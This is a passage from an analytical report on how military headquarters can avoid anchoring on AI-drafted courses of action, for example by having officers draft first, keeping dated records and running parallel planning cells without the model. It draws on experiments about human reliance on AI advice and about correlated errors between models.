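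Two COAs with equal total scores may have opposite strengths. A written list of differences between the staff's plan and the model's can make these clear by showing where each plan puts the main effort, when it commits the reserve, and what it assumes about the enemy. For each difference, an officer could note which fact would settle the matter. In the trial with 70 physicians, the model wrote the comparison, but a headquarters would do better to have an officer write the list, or at least check it against both plans, because whoever writes it decides which differences the commander sees.

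### Experiments with intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have for years taught a method that uses a similar table, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and picks the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes.

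Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organization. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and had to use it. The others could work as they liked. All had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers gave them the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and the share of each tribe that each fact applied to. From this information, the researchers could calculate the most probable tribe, at 46%.

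| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 80% | 19% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

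(The 19% and the 100% cover only the 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison.)

The trained analysts considered more of the evidence, and far more of them checked their conclusions. But they were no more likely to find the right answer, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

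Some of the reasons also apply to COA matrices. ACH reduced detailed percentages to a five-level scale, which helps explain why so many trained analysts ended up with ties. Ranking COAs discards information similarly. ACH also has no place for the sizes of the tribes, and few of the trained analysts used them. A staff focused on filling in its table could likewise forget a consideration that has no row or column.

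Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix on their own initiative, so the result is better evidence about ACH than about writing options down side by side. ACH is also used to judge which explanation is true, not which plan is best. Analysts using it are supposed to ignore supporting evidence, whereas a COA matrix counts advantages. Only five of the 25 trained analysts did this by relying solely on evidence against each tribe.

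Other studies provide little more support for ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe a 24-person experiment by Lehner and others in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants without analytic experience. In another study, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Mandel and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy from ACH, but their data came from the same 50 analysts, so this is not independent confirmation.

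Whitesmith tested effects closer to anchoring. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that she found ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial-position effects, in which the order of information changes people's conclusions. A staff that reads the model's draft first faces this kind of problem, although a finished plan is a stronger influence than one early piece of evidence. Her result is a reason to doubt that completing a table afterwards can undo the draft's influence.

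Asking officers to consider the opposite case may work better than a table. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people dismissed conflicting evidence less readily after imagining how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. A chief of staff could ask an officer whether they would have given COA 2 the same score for simplicity if the model had recommended it. Nobody appears to have tested that question on planners, but asking it takes only a few seconds.

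### Dividing a decision into steps

A decision matrix also divides one large judgment into several small ones. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps people use AI advice. The researchers recruited 284 people online and analyzed the answers of the 233 who remained after exclusions. Participants used excerpts from Wikipedia to judge whether ten claims were true, and a language model had split each claim into three smaller facts. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right about seven of the ten.

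Two groups judged each claim as a whole, and one of them also saw the AI's verdict on each smaller fact alongside its final advice. The other two groups checked the smaller facts one at a time before judging the claim. One of these groups also had to rate how useful each excerpt was, a step meant to work like a cognitive forcing function. The first two columns below average the published results for the individual claims.

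| Correct final answers | AI was right (7 claims) | AI was wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, AI's final verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Whole claim, AI's steps also shown | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| One fact at a time, AI's steps also shown | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| One fact at a time, with ratings of excerpts | 74% | 32% | 62% |

The simplest procedure gave the best results. The researchers conclude that working in steps can help when the advice is misleading, but it helped on only two of the three misleading claims. The share of correct answers rose from 9% to 26% on one claim and from 59% to 63% on another, but fell from 33% to 15% on the third, so the average barely changed. Adding ratings worsened the results, and people in that group reported the highest mental demand.

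The second row of the table covers cases where people answered correctly and the AI then contradicted them. Those who saw only the AI's final verdict kept their own answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 47% for those who also saw its intermediate steps. If a staff lets a model fill in its matrix, the subscores could also lead officers to abandon correct judgments, by making a wrong recommendation look as if someone had checked it. People who worked through the steps themselves before seeing the AI's version kept their answer 65% of the time, which favors having officers enter their own scores first.

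The half of participants who judged the smaller facts more accurately also did better overall, at 70% compared with 58% for the other half. This may only show that careful or able people do well at both, since the researchers did not assign anyone to be accurate. The participants were online workers checking facts that can be looked up, and only three of the claims came with wrong advice. The AI also chose the steps. A staff that divides the problem by its own criteria might gain more, or might just take longer.

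### Justifying a choice or explaining it

Military critics usually object that a matrix justifies a choice the staff has already made. Brender reports that choosing a COA feels redundant to staffs with only one real option. Such a staff can adjust the weights until the intended COA wins, and the worked example shows how little adjustment that may take. Gallitelli is concerned about false precision. He argues that courage, chance and the enemy's reactions decide battles and that no formula captures them, so commanders should not rely too heavily on numerical outputs, including those of AI systems that generate COAs.

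This criticism is more serious when an AI model is involved. Officers who fill in a matrix to support their commander's preference are at least backing a choice made by someone with experience and responsibility for the result. If they fill it in to support a model's recommendation, the commander may receive what looks like the product of staff analysis, although no officer made the choice.

A written matrix still gives others something to check. Schropfer accepts that the inputs are largely subjective and that nobody should decide on the totals alone, but still considers the matrix useful to officers who understand how it works. The experiment with intelligence analysts supports both sides. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so completing one did not ensure that they followed it. But the researchers could see the mismatch because the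 analysts had written down their scores.

A commander gets this benefit only if the record shows the order of events as well as the final numbers. A table with COA 1 ahead by 17 to 15 looks the same whether the staff set the weight for surprise before reading the model's draft or raised it from 2 to 3 afterwards. If the record includes dated weights and each officer's original scores, the commander can see that change and ask the staff to explain it.

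## Staff-first drafting when planning time is short

Separate scores, dated weights and first drafts all take time, which is shortest when an order arrives late. A brigade with three days until it attacks can easily spend forty-five minutes drafting without the model, but if it has six hours, that is an eighth of its time. Experiments suggest that people also rely more on AI advice when they are hurried, so human-first sequencing may be most useful when a staff has the least time for it. A staff can shorten it to a few minutes of private notes, but the shorter versions protect less, and no published experiment appears to have tested any of them on a military staff.

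### What 45 minutes costs

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters with 72 hours until execution keeps 24 for its own planning. With six hours it keeps two. The share of its time that goes to unaided drafting is

share = drafting time / (time until execution / 3)

so halving the time until execution doubles the share. The table applies this to four kinds of first draft. The durations are assumptions for illustration, and a practiced staff might need less.

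| Time until execution | Headquarters' third | Complete COAs (4 hours) | One-page sketches (45 minutes) | Silent notes (15 minutes) | Short list (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 17% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 50% | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| 12 hours | 4 hours | 100% | 19% | 6% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | impossible | 38% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 hours | 1 hour | impossible | 75% | 25% | 17% |

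These shares overstate the time lost if only some of the staff drafts. Three planners who sketch for 45 minutes use 2.25 officer-hours. A staff of 14 has 28 officer-hours in a two-hour window, so the sketches take 8% of its labor. The other eleven officers need useful work meanwhile, such as checking routes and ammunition, and whatever depends on the COA still has to wait. Officers who have sketched a plan already know the ground when they read the model's plan, so the time they spent is not entirely lost.

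If a headquarters runs 45 minutes late, its battalions lose that time. With six hours until execution, they would have 3 hours 15 minutes instead of four hours, about a fifth less.

Hurried human drafts can also be poor. Breaking Defense (2026) reports an Air Force test in which people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of them viable and tactically valid. The scenario was deliberately complex and unfamiliar, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a staff would do on familiar work. A weak first draft can still show what the staff thinks, though officers may become attached to it.

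### From complete COAs to a short list

The versions differ in what the staff can later compare with the model's plan.

| First draft | What it preserves | What it leaves out | When to open the model's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete COAs, drawn by hand | The whole concept, with forces, tasks and timings | Options that nobody on the staff thought of | After the staff has screened its COAs and before the wargame |
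| One-page sketches | The main effort, the sequence of events and the use of the reserve | Supply, exact timings and smaller tasks | When the planners have handed in their sketches |
| Silent individual notes | Each officer's preferred approach and main worry | How the parts of a plan fit together | When the chief of staff has collected every note |
| A list of decisive points, risks and assumptions | What the staff thinks any plan must deal with | An alternative plan | When the staff has agreed on the list |

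When there is time for it, the sketch probably gives the most benefit for the time it takes. A page is enough for the staff to record where to attack, in what order and with what reserve, which are the choices where anchoring on a model's draft could do the most damage. The staff can leave road timings until later, but planners may then accept the model's timings too easily and should check them separately.

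Silent notes take less time than a joint sketch and preserve disagreement that the sketch can lose. If six officers write for ten minutes before anyone speaks, the chief of staff may find that four would attack in the north and two in the south. In an open discussion, those two might have gone along with the operations officer without mentioning the south.

The list is the weakest version of staff-first drafting. A decisive point is a place, event or factor that gives a marked advantage to the side that controls it. If the staff has written down that all its supplies depend on one bridge, it will probably notice when the model's plan leaves that bridge unguarded. But the list doesn't record a first answer, so it can't be used to measure how far the staff moves after seeing the model's plan. The list resembles the question about hidden assumptions that worked well in the experiment on AI-written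 plans, but officers write the list before they see a plan. That change is untested.

A headquarters could choose between the versions by capping unaided drafting at a set share of its planning time, such as a tenth. That allows 2 hours 24 minutes when execution is 72 hours away, 48 minutes at 24 hours, and 12 minutes at six. No experiment supports a tenth over some other fraction, but the commander can set the cap before time is short.

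With two hours to plan, the officers might spend the first 20 minutes reading the mission, intent and limits in the order from higher headquarters. Meanwhile, one officer gives the same order to the model and saves its draft unread. The staff then spends 12 minutes writing notes in silence and eight more agreeing on an approach in two or three sentences. They open the model's draft at minute 40, which leaves 80 minutes to compare it with their own approach, choose between them, check the details and issue the order.

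### What doctrine allows when planning is abbreviated

The MDMP lets a commander save time in several ways, such as ordering the staff to develop a single COA, giving more detailed guidance, and having subordinate units plan alongside the headquarters. But trainers at the Army's combat training centers mostly agree that skipping a whole step often makes the mission go worse.

Who drafts first matters more when the commander orders a single COA, because the staff has no others to compare with the model's draft. The commander could therefore have the staff sketch the COA and then ask the model to look for faults in it. If there isn't time for a sketch, the staff can write silent notes before opening the model's COA.

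Once an operation is under way, the Army uses a shorter method. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a commercial summary of the doctrine, describes how staff members watch for differences between what is happening and what the order led them to expect. The chief of operations and a few others compare the two. If the plan needs adjusting, they recommend a course of action or get the commander's guidance for developing one.

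There is no time for three sketches, but the existing order already records what the headquarters intended before the model suggested a change. The chief of operations could add one sentence, such as "commit the reserve in the south now", before reading the model's suggestion. That takes seconds and shows whether the suggestion changed anyone's mind. If a model wrote most of the existing order, though, the order is a poor record of human judgment.

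Smaller units have even less time. In *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, Perez (2025) contrasts the four to eight hours that students get to plan in Army schools with the one or two hours that units may have in the field after a short-notice change of orders. The paper he introduces, *Planning in a Time Constrained Environment*, recommends simple plays that companies and platoons rehearse beforehand. For example, when a company commander announces a movement to contact with two platoons forward and one back, each platoon leader has an initial plan and knows which three rehearsals to run.

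A play can serve as a first answer that people drafted long before the mission. If the commander names one before consulting the model, human-first sequencing takes almost no time. Plays can also anchor people, because a commander may pick a familiar one that doesn't suit the ground. In that case, the model's draft could be a useful challenge.

### Anchoring when people are hurried

The clearest evidence on time pressure and anchoring comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained experts, nearly all pathologists, estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, and two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they did half the images against a ten-second countdown.

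| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate in a statistical model | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight of the expert's own earlier estimate in the model | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice, as a share of all estimates made with AI | 7% | 7% |
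| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts moved their estimates further toward the AI's advice under time pressure, and the rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgments more often, but when judgments were overturned, it left the final estimates further from the truth. Each condition had only 19 such cases, so the difference in error is tentative.

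Some of the extra reliance may have been sensible. The experts' own estimates got worse under the countdown while the AI's stayed the same, so the best weight for its advice rose. If the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried expert's, the formula for the best weight gives 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, using average errors in place of typical ones. That rise is about as large as the one the researchers measured. Because the AI's error is assumed, the calculation shows only that greater reliance under pressure need not be a mistake. Hurried experts with AI also had a lower average error than unhurried experts without it.

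The two-week gap also affects the measurement. Experts who estimate the same image twice often give different answers even without advice, and the reliance score counts any change as reliance, including a change away from the AI. If estimates vary more when people hurry, some of the apparent rise in reliance is noise. The experts also did not record a first answer immediately before seeing the advice. Rosbach and colleagues tested no countermeasure and name forcing functions under time pressure as a subject for future work.

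In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice. Lay people online played doctors, using a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. When timed, participants saw one clock for the whole shift and another showing the recommended 60 seconds per patient. In the first experiment, each of the 159 participants worked both with and without the clocks.

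| | Score, no clocks | Seconds per patient, no clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Score, with clocks | Seconds per patient, with clocks | Overreliance, with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 0.74 | 48 | 51% | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Own answer first | 0.75 | 65 | 37% | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |

(The score is 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for an acceptable one. Overreliance here includes accepting the inferior medicine.)

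Answering before seeing the advice took 17 seconds longer in both conditions. This added 35% to the time taken without the clocks and 44% with them. A headquarters faces the same problem, since a given delay takes up a larger share of a shorter planning period. The rise in overreliance among those who saw advice first was not statistically significant, perhaps because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was removed.

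Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 participants worked either with the clocks throughout or without them. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster and relied more on flawed advice than those who answered first. Without time pressure, the two orders did not differ significantly on either measure. This supports the idea that answering first protects people most when they are hurried, although overall accuracy was similar in both orders.

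Seeing the advice first works better when the amount of output matters. At the speeds in the table, a five-minute shift with the clocks would earn about 5.5 points with advice first and 4.0 with answers first. A brigade needs only one sound plan, so this comparison is less relevant to choosing its COA. It is more relevant to the dozens of small decisions in an order, such as road timings, where a staff may do better to start from the model's answer and check it.

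Time pressure can also make people worse at judging when to follow advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), it lowered both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, meaning that people more often rejected right advice and more often gave up their own right answers. Their accuracy fell too. Accuracy also fell among participants who stood to lose money, even though they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's. Extra minutes for a first draft may therefore achieve little if officers spend them worrying about the deadline.

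The effect of time pressure may depend on which part of the work is hurried. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which time pressure raised or lowered people's reliance on AI after they had first answered on their own, depending on the task and when the pressure began. A chief of staff who sets aside 12 minutes for notes should also leave time to compare them with the model's plan. Otherwise, officers may keep their own approach or adopt the model's without examining either.

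### A brigade that built its COAs by hand

The most detailed account of staff-first drafting in a working headquarters comes from three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division. They described a recent exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each and kept to the one-third/two-thirds rule.

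An AI tool first searched the division's order for tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. A second tool drafted parts of the mission analysis. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer then built the COAs by hand at the map, without asking a model for options. About 12 hours into one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through the chosen concept for 20 minutes while software transcribed it. An AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order within 30 minutes. The executive officer also had a model write hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

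Talking through the plan aloud may be the most useful idea here for a hurried staff, because officers can describe a plan faster than they can write one, and the transcript records their own concept before a model rewrites it. A twenty-minute discussion takes up 17% of a two-hour planning period, but it adds little to the total time because the recording also supplies the draft order. A headquarters that also wants an independent plan from the model should get it before giving the model the transcript.

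The brigade was less strict about human-first sequencing in mission analysis. The captains write that, under a deadline, a staff with a structured draft behaves very differently from one facing empty paragraphs. They see this as an advantage, and it probably is for lists of tasks. But the officers built their COAs on an analysis that tools had helped draft, so the tools may have influenced how they saw the problem. Officers checked the essential tasks, assumptions and risks, though the account doesn't say whether anyone wrote their own before seeing the tools' versions.

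The section chiefs caught invented names for control measures, wrong unit designations, phase lines in reverse order, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains credit training and discipline. They don't report how long the checking took or how many errors reached the final orders, and participants can count only the errors that somebody noticed.

The exercise also had no comparison brigade. The captains say their pace was well above what most brigades achieve, but the exercise doesn't establish how much of that came from the tools, a capable staff or drawing the COAs by hand. A headquarters that spends 23 hours planning and uses no more than a third of the available time needs at least 69 hours before execution. The brigade therefore showed that hand-built COAs can fit into roughly the 72-hour case, but not what would happen with six hours.

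The captains recommend writing the limits on AI into a unit's procedures before the unit comes under operational pressure. They also expect connections to fail in combat and want staffs to rehearse without the tools. Regularly drafting by hand would give a staff some of that practice.

### What the staff colleges tried

At the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model tool in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–2025. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) uses student surveys and the vendor's usage data to show that students used the tool far more in the early stages, especially mission analysis, than later. The few who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps, perhaps because they had become more skilled with it or were keener to begin with.

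Students also used the model more outside their own specialties. An artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the final exercise, which had larger staffs and more officers in familiar jobs, students felt less need for the model and often asked one another instead. A full staff of specialists might therefore be somewhat protected from anchoring without any special rule, while a short-handed staff would rely on the model most in the fields where its officers were least able to judge the answers.

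Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to compare their own analysis with the model's at set checkpoints, such as initial mission analysis, COA comparison and risk assessment. They aim to get teams to use the model more, not to prevent anchoring. But the comparison requires the team to have its own analysis, so the checkpoints could also prevent anchoring if the team finished that analysis before seeing the model's. Three 15-minute checkpoints would take 45 minutes, as long as the sketches, which is too much for a two-hour budget. A hurried staff could keep only the first checkpoint, since a mistake about the problem affects every COA that follows.

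The US Army Command and General Staff College has tried models in several parts of the MDMP. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes 14 students who did a mission analysis mostly by hand while two others worked in parallel using a set of AI agents. The larger group took about five hours (the listed parts add up to five and a half). The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents. The pair's briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the larger group's, or 90% when slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams were excluded. It lacked some elements, including risk assessments.

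The three hours saved would be enough for four 45-minute drafting sessions. The best practical argument that staff-first drafting is feasible under a short deadline is that a headquarters can use the model for lists and formatting, then spend the time saved sketching COAs without it. RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human Machine Teams* (2026) similarly separates routine staff work from the creative work of planning. However, the time saved in the college's experiment is uncertain. It comes from one trial with two teams, and the participants judged the products themselves. The score measured resemblance to the human briefing, so a better analysis that differed from it would have scored lower.

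In a second experiment, two of the same officers and a colleague used a model to adjudicate a wargame of two COAs. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that detailed prompts listing every friendly action skewed the results toward the friendly side, while simpler prompts gave more realistic ones. In one turn, three friendly companies faced more than five enemy companies. The model left the friendly force at 75% of its combat power and the enemy at 40%, which the staff found too optimistic. The model's result was based on fully effective air and artillery support, while the officers had unconsciously assumed much less. With marginal air and artillery support, the friendly force fell to 55%.

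The disagreement was useful because the officers had their own expectation to compare with the result. They conclude that the model's reasoning was sound, but the reruns show only that its results changed in the expected direction when the support changed, not that 75% was a realistic figure.

A third group, described in *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), started with the model's assessments. These students had no intelligence officer and used Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, to judge which of five courses of action an enemy was following. The model wrote a report on each of 40 new pieces of information, and the students discussed and disputed its assessments. It finally gave one course of action a 60% to 65% probability and another 30% to 35%. The students thought it had given too little weight to heavy bridging equipment that pointed to the one it rated less likely.

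The students did not accept everything the model wrote. But they had not recorded their own probabilities before each report, so nobody can tell how far the model had already influenced them. Writing down five percentages before each report would have taken perhaps a minute and shown this. The article also doesn't say which side was right about the bridging equipment.

Other schools have reported similar work in less detail. The official U.S. Army news story *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that an AI agent found blind spots in students' courses of action. Students at the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School built their own AI tools for an amphibious planning exercise in February 2026, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*. These accounts show that officers can fit models into planning, but neither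 measures anchoring.

### Direct evidence from military staffs

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned military staffs to draft before or after seeing a model's plan. The parallel mission analysis at the Army college had the closest setup, with the larger team working mostly without AI and the other team using it. But nobody then gave the larger team the AI briefing to see what it would change, and neither team started from that briefing.

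The best measurement of military people's reliance on AI comes from a survey of individuals. In May 2025, researchers surveyed 236 West Point cadets on a hypothetical task of identifying military targets and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken an earlier survey. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken AI and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. West Point's teaching about AI may explain the difference, as the outlet suggests, but cadets also differ from the public in many other ways. A cadet answering a survey is also under much less pressure than an officer working in a headquarters.

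Predictions about tired staffs therefore still rest on experience and argument. William Barry and Lt. Col. Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect staffs in combat to accept machine-made COAs too readily. A division operations officer told them that a shortage of people or experience often makes it easier "to edit than create". The pathologists' results make Barry and Wilcox's expectation more plausible, but a ten-second countdown is very different from hours of planning with too few people.

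A staff college could test whether drafting first helps when time is short, because several groups of its officers can plan the same mission. Half the groups could get eight hours and half two. Within each half, randomly chosen groups would write notes or sketches before opening the model's draft. The draft would contain a few planted errors and one good idea that staffs usually miss. Instructors who didn't know which order a group had used would grade the final plans. The number of planted errors left in the plans would measure overreliance, and how often groups adopted the good idea would show whether drafting first had made officers less willing to learn from the model.

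## Separate planning cells that work without the model

Officers who each draft first can still miss the same danger, because they all read the same model's output afterwards. Suppose five officers sketch five different attacks, and three of them note that every supply route crosses one bridge. The model's draft then contains a persuasive argument that the enemy can't reach the bridge in time. If the argument is wrong, it misleads all five officers, and the three may drop their warnings in a single meeting. A parallel cell works without the model, so it gives the commander one plan that this argument has not influenced.

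### When both cells miss the same danger

Suppose each of two cells has probability p of missing a particular danger. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If the cells tend to miss the same things, the probability is higher:

probability that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two cells' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the cells always miss the same dangers. Each cell's miss is a yes-or-no event with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p). Multiplying this variance by r gives the covariance, which is how much the chance of a joint miss exceeds p².

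With p at 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Both cells miss the danger | Only one cell misses it | Neither misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 34% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 21% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |

One cell alone would miss the danger 30% of the time. Adding a second cell lowers the chance that both miss it to 9% if their errors are independent, but only to about 26% if their errors correlate at 0.8.

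These figures assume that the commander acts on every warning. The second cell helps only when one cell sees a danger that the other missed and the commander believes the cell that saw it. A commander who picked one of the two plans at random and ignored the other would be back at 30%, whatever the value of r. The benefit therefore depends as much on how the cells compare their plans as on how well they are kept separate.

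### Why a second model is a poor substitute

A headquarters short of officers might ask another company's model for the second plan. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With these correlations and p still at 0.3, the formula gives a 25% chance that two models would both miss a danger and an 11% to 15% chance that two people would. These estimates are only a rough guide, because measuring errors against the same yes-or-no outcomes creates correlation. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

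Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not necessarily be more independent.

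Voting among models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. If planning cells voted, the majority could similarly outvote a cell whose warning was correct.

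The evidence on open-ended tasks such as planning is similar but less precise. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied short metaphors and found that each of three model families produced less variety than every group of human writers.

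People share errors too, so a human cell will not bring r to zero. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed thousands of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project and found that three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as three equally accurate, independent forecasters would have been. Teammates, who saw one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters randomly assigned the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, and years at the same staff college could matter more than a forecasting course. But the result suggests that a chief of staff should worry more about what the two cells read during planning than about where their officers studied.

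AI advice can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help during the task were more accurate and made fewer errors in common, so combining their judgments also improved accuracy more. This was probably because the AI was right about cases that many people got wrong. A model that reliably caught the dangers officers usually overlook would have the same effect on a staff. The parallel cell is meant to catch the dangers that the model overlooks.

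### Groups that share a model

Discussion lets several people challenge the advice, but it may not offer the same protection as a second cell. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 92 groups of two or three people with 93 individuals. Everyone predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend and saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, from the start. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

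| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In the chat logs, some groups opened with the AI's prediction and some that could not agree used it to break the tie, which may partly explain why groups followed it more. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants relied on the AI less, but they were no more accurate. The participants were online workers, the tool was right only about 57% of the time, and nobody had to answer before seeing its prediction, so a staff that drafts its own plan before seeing the AI's may behave differently. *Better Together?* (2025),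 a field experiment in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have helped an algorithm succeed there, though it could not compare teams with individuals directly.

Advice is more persuasive when advisers agree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with two AIs. They switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, compared with 68% on average. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. A commander who sees two matching plans should therefore ask first whether the same model influenced both.

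*More Isn't Always Better* found that a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Small panels of AIs improved accuracy over a single AI, but larger panels did not improve it further. These results favor one parallel cell over three or four, as far as findings about AI advisers apply to groups of officers.

Convergence also happens between groups that never meet. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six comparisons covering 1,017 people and found that people with AI help produced ideas that were less varied by about 0.86 standard deviations. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play while players converged on similar openings. In a RealClearWire essay, Luke Herrington of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies argues that an enemy could give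 a similar model a similar problem and anticipate the plan. His argument is untested, but it gives a division a reason to want some plans that did not start from a model, even if the model's plans are individually good.

Better prompting may help a little. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that stories in an earlier experiment converged partly because every writer received similar AI ideas, and that giving the model different personas can counter this. A staff could ask for one plan from a logistician's viewpoint and another from an engineer's. The plans would probably look more varied, but both could still contain the model's error about the bridge.

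The most detailed recent experiment on teams, *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examined the timing of a model's ideas. It randomly assigned 148 three-student teams to different periods of access to the same model during a 40-minute product-design task. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 choosing and developing the best, and 10 on a final review.

| | No AI | AI while collecting ideas | AI while choosing |
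|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas written down before choosing | 3.9 | 19.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of those ideas that reached the submission | 32% | 32% | 11% |
| Experts' creativity score | 4.39 | 4.88 | 4.52 |

Teams that first got the model when they were choosing among ideas largely dropped the ones they had already written down. Some of the model's text went into their submissions without appearing in the team's chat, because only the person who asked could see the model's answer. Experts rated the kind of idea that was dropped no higher than the kind that replaced it, so the experiment isn't evidence that dropping those ideas did harm. It does show that a team can do its own thinking first and still submit something that came mostly from the model. The same could happen to a parallel cell when it sees the other plan.

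### How to run two cells

No published experiment appears to have tested a parallel cell in a headquarters, so the procedure below is based on the findings on shared errors and on how staffs already plan. One cell uses the model, though its officers can still write their own first drafts. The other has no access to the model or its output.

| Both cells receive | The cell without the model must not see |
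|---|---|
| The full order from higher headquarters, with its maps and annexes | AI-written summaries of the order |
| The commander's written guidance | Problem statements or evaluation criteria that a model drafted |
| The original intelligence reports | AI-written assessments of the enemy |
| Current figures for troops, fuel and ammunition | The model's COAs, including their names and sketches |
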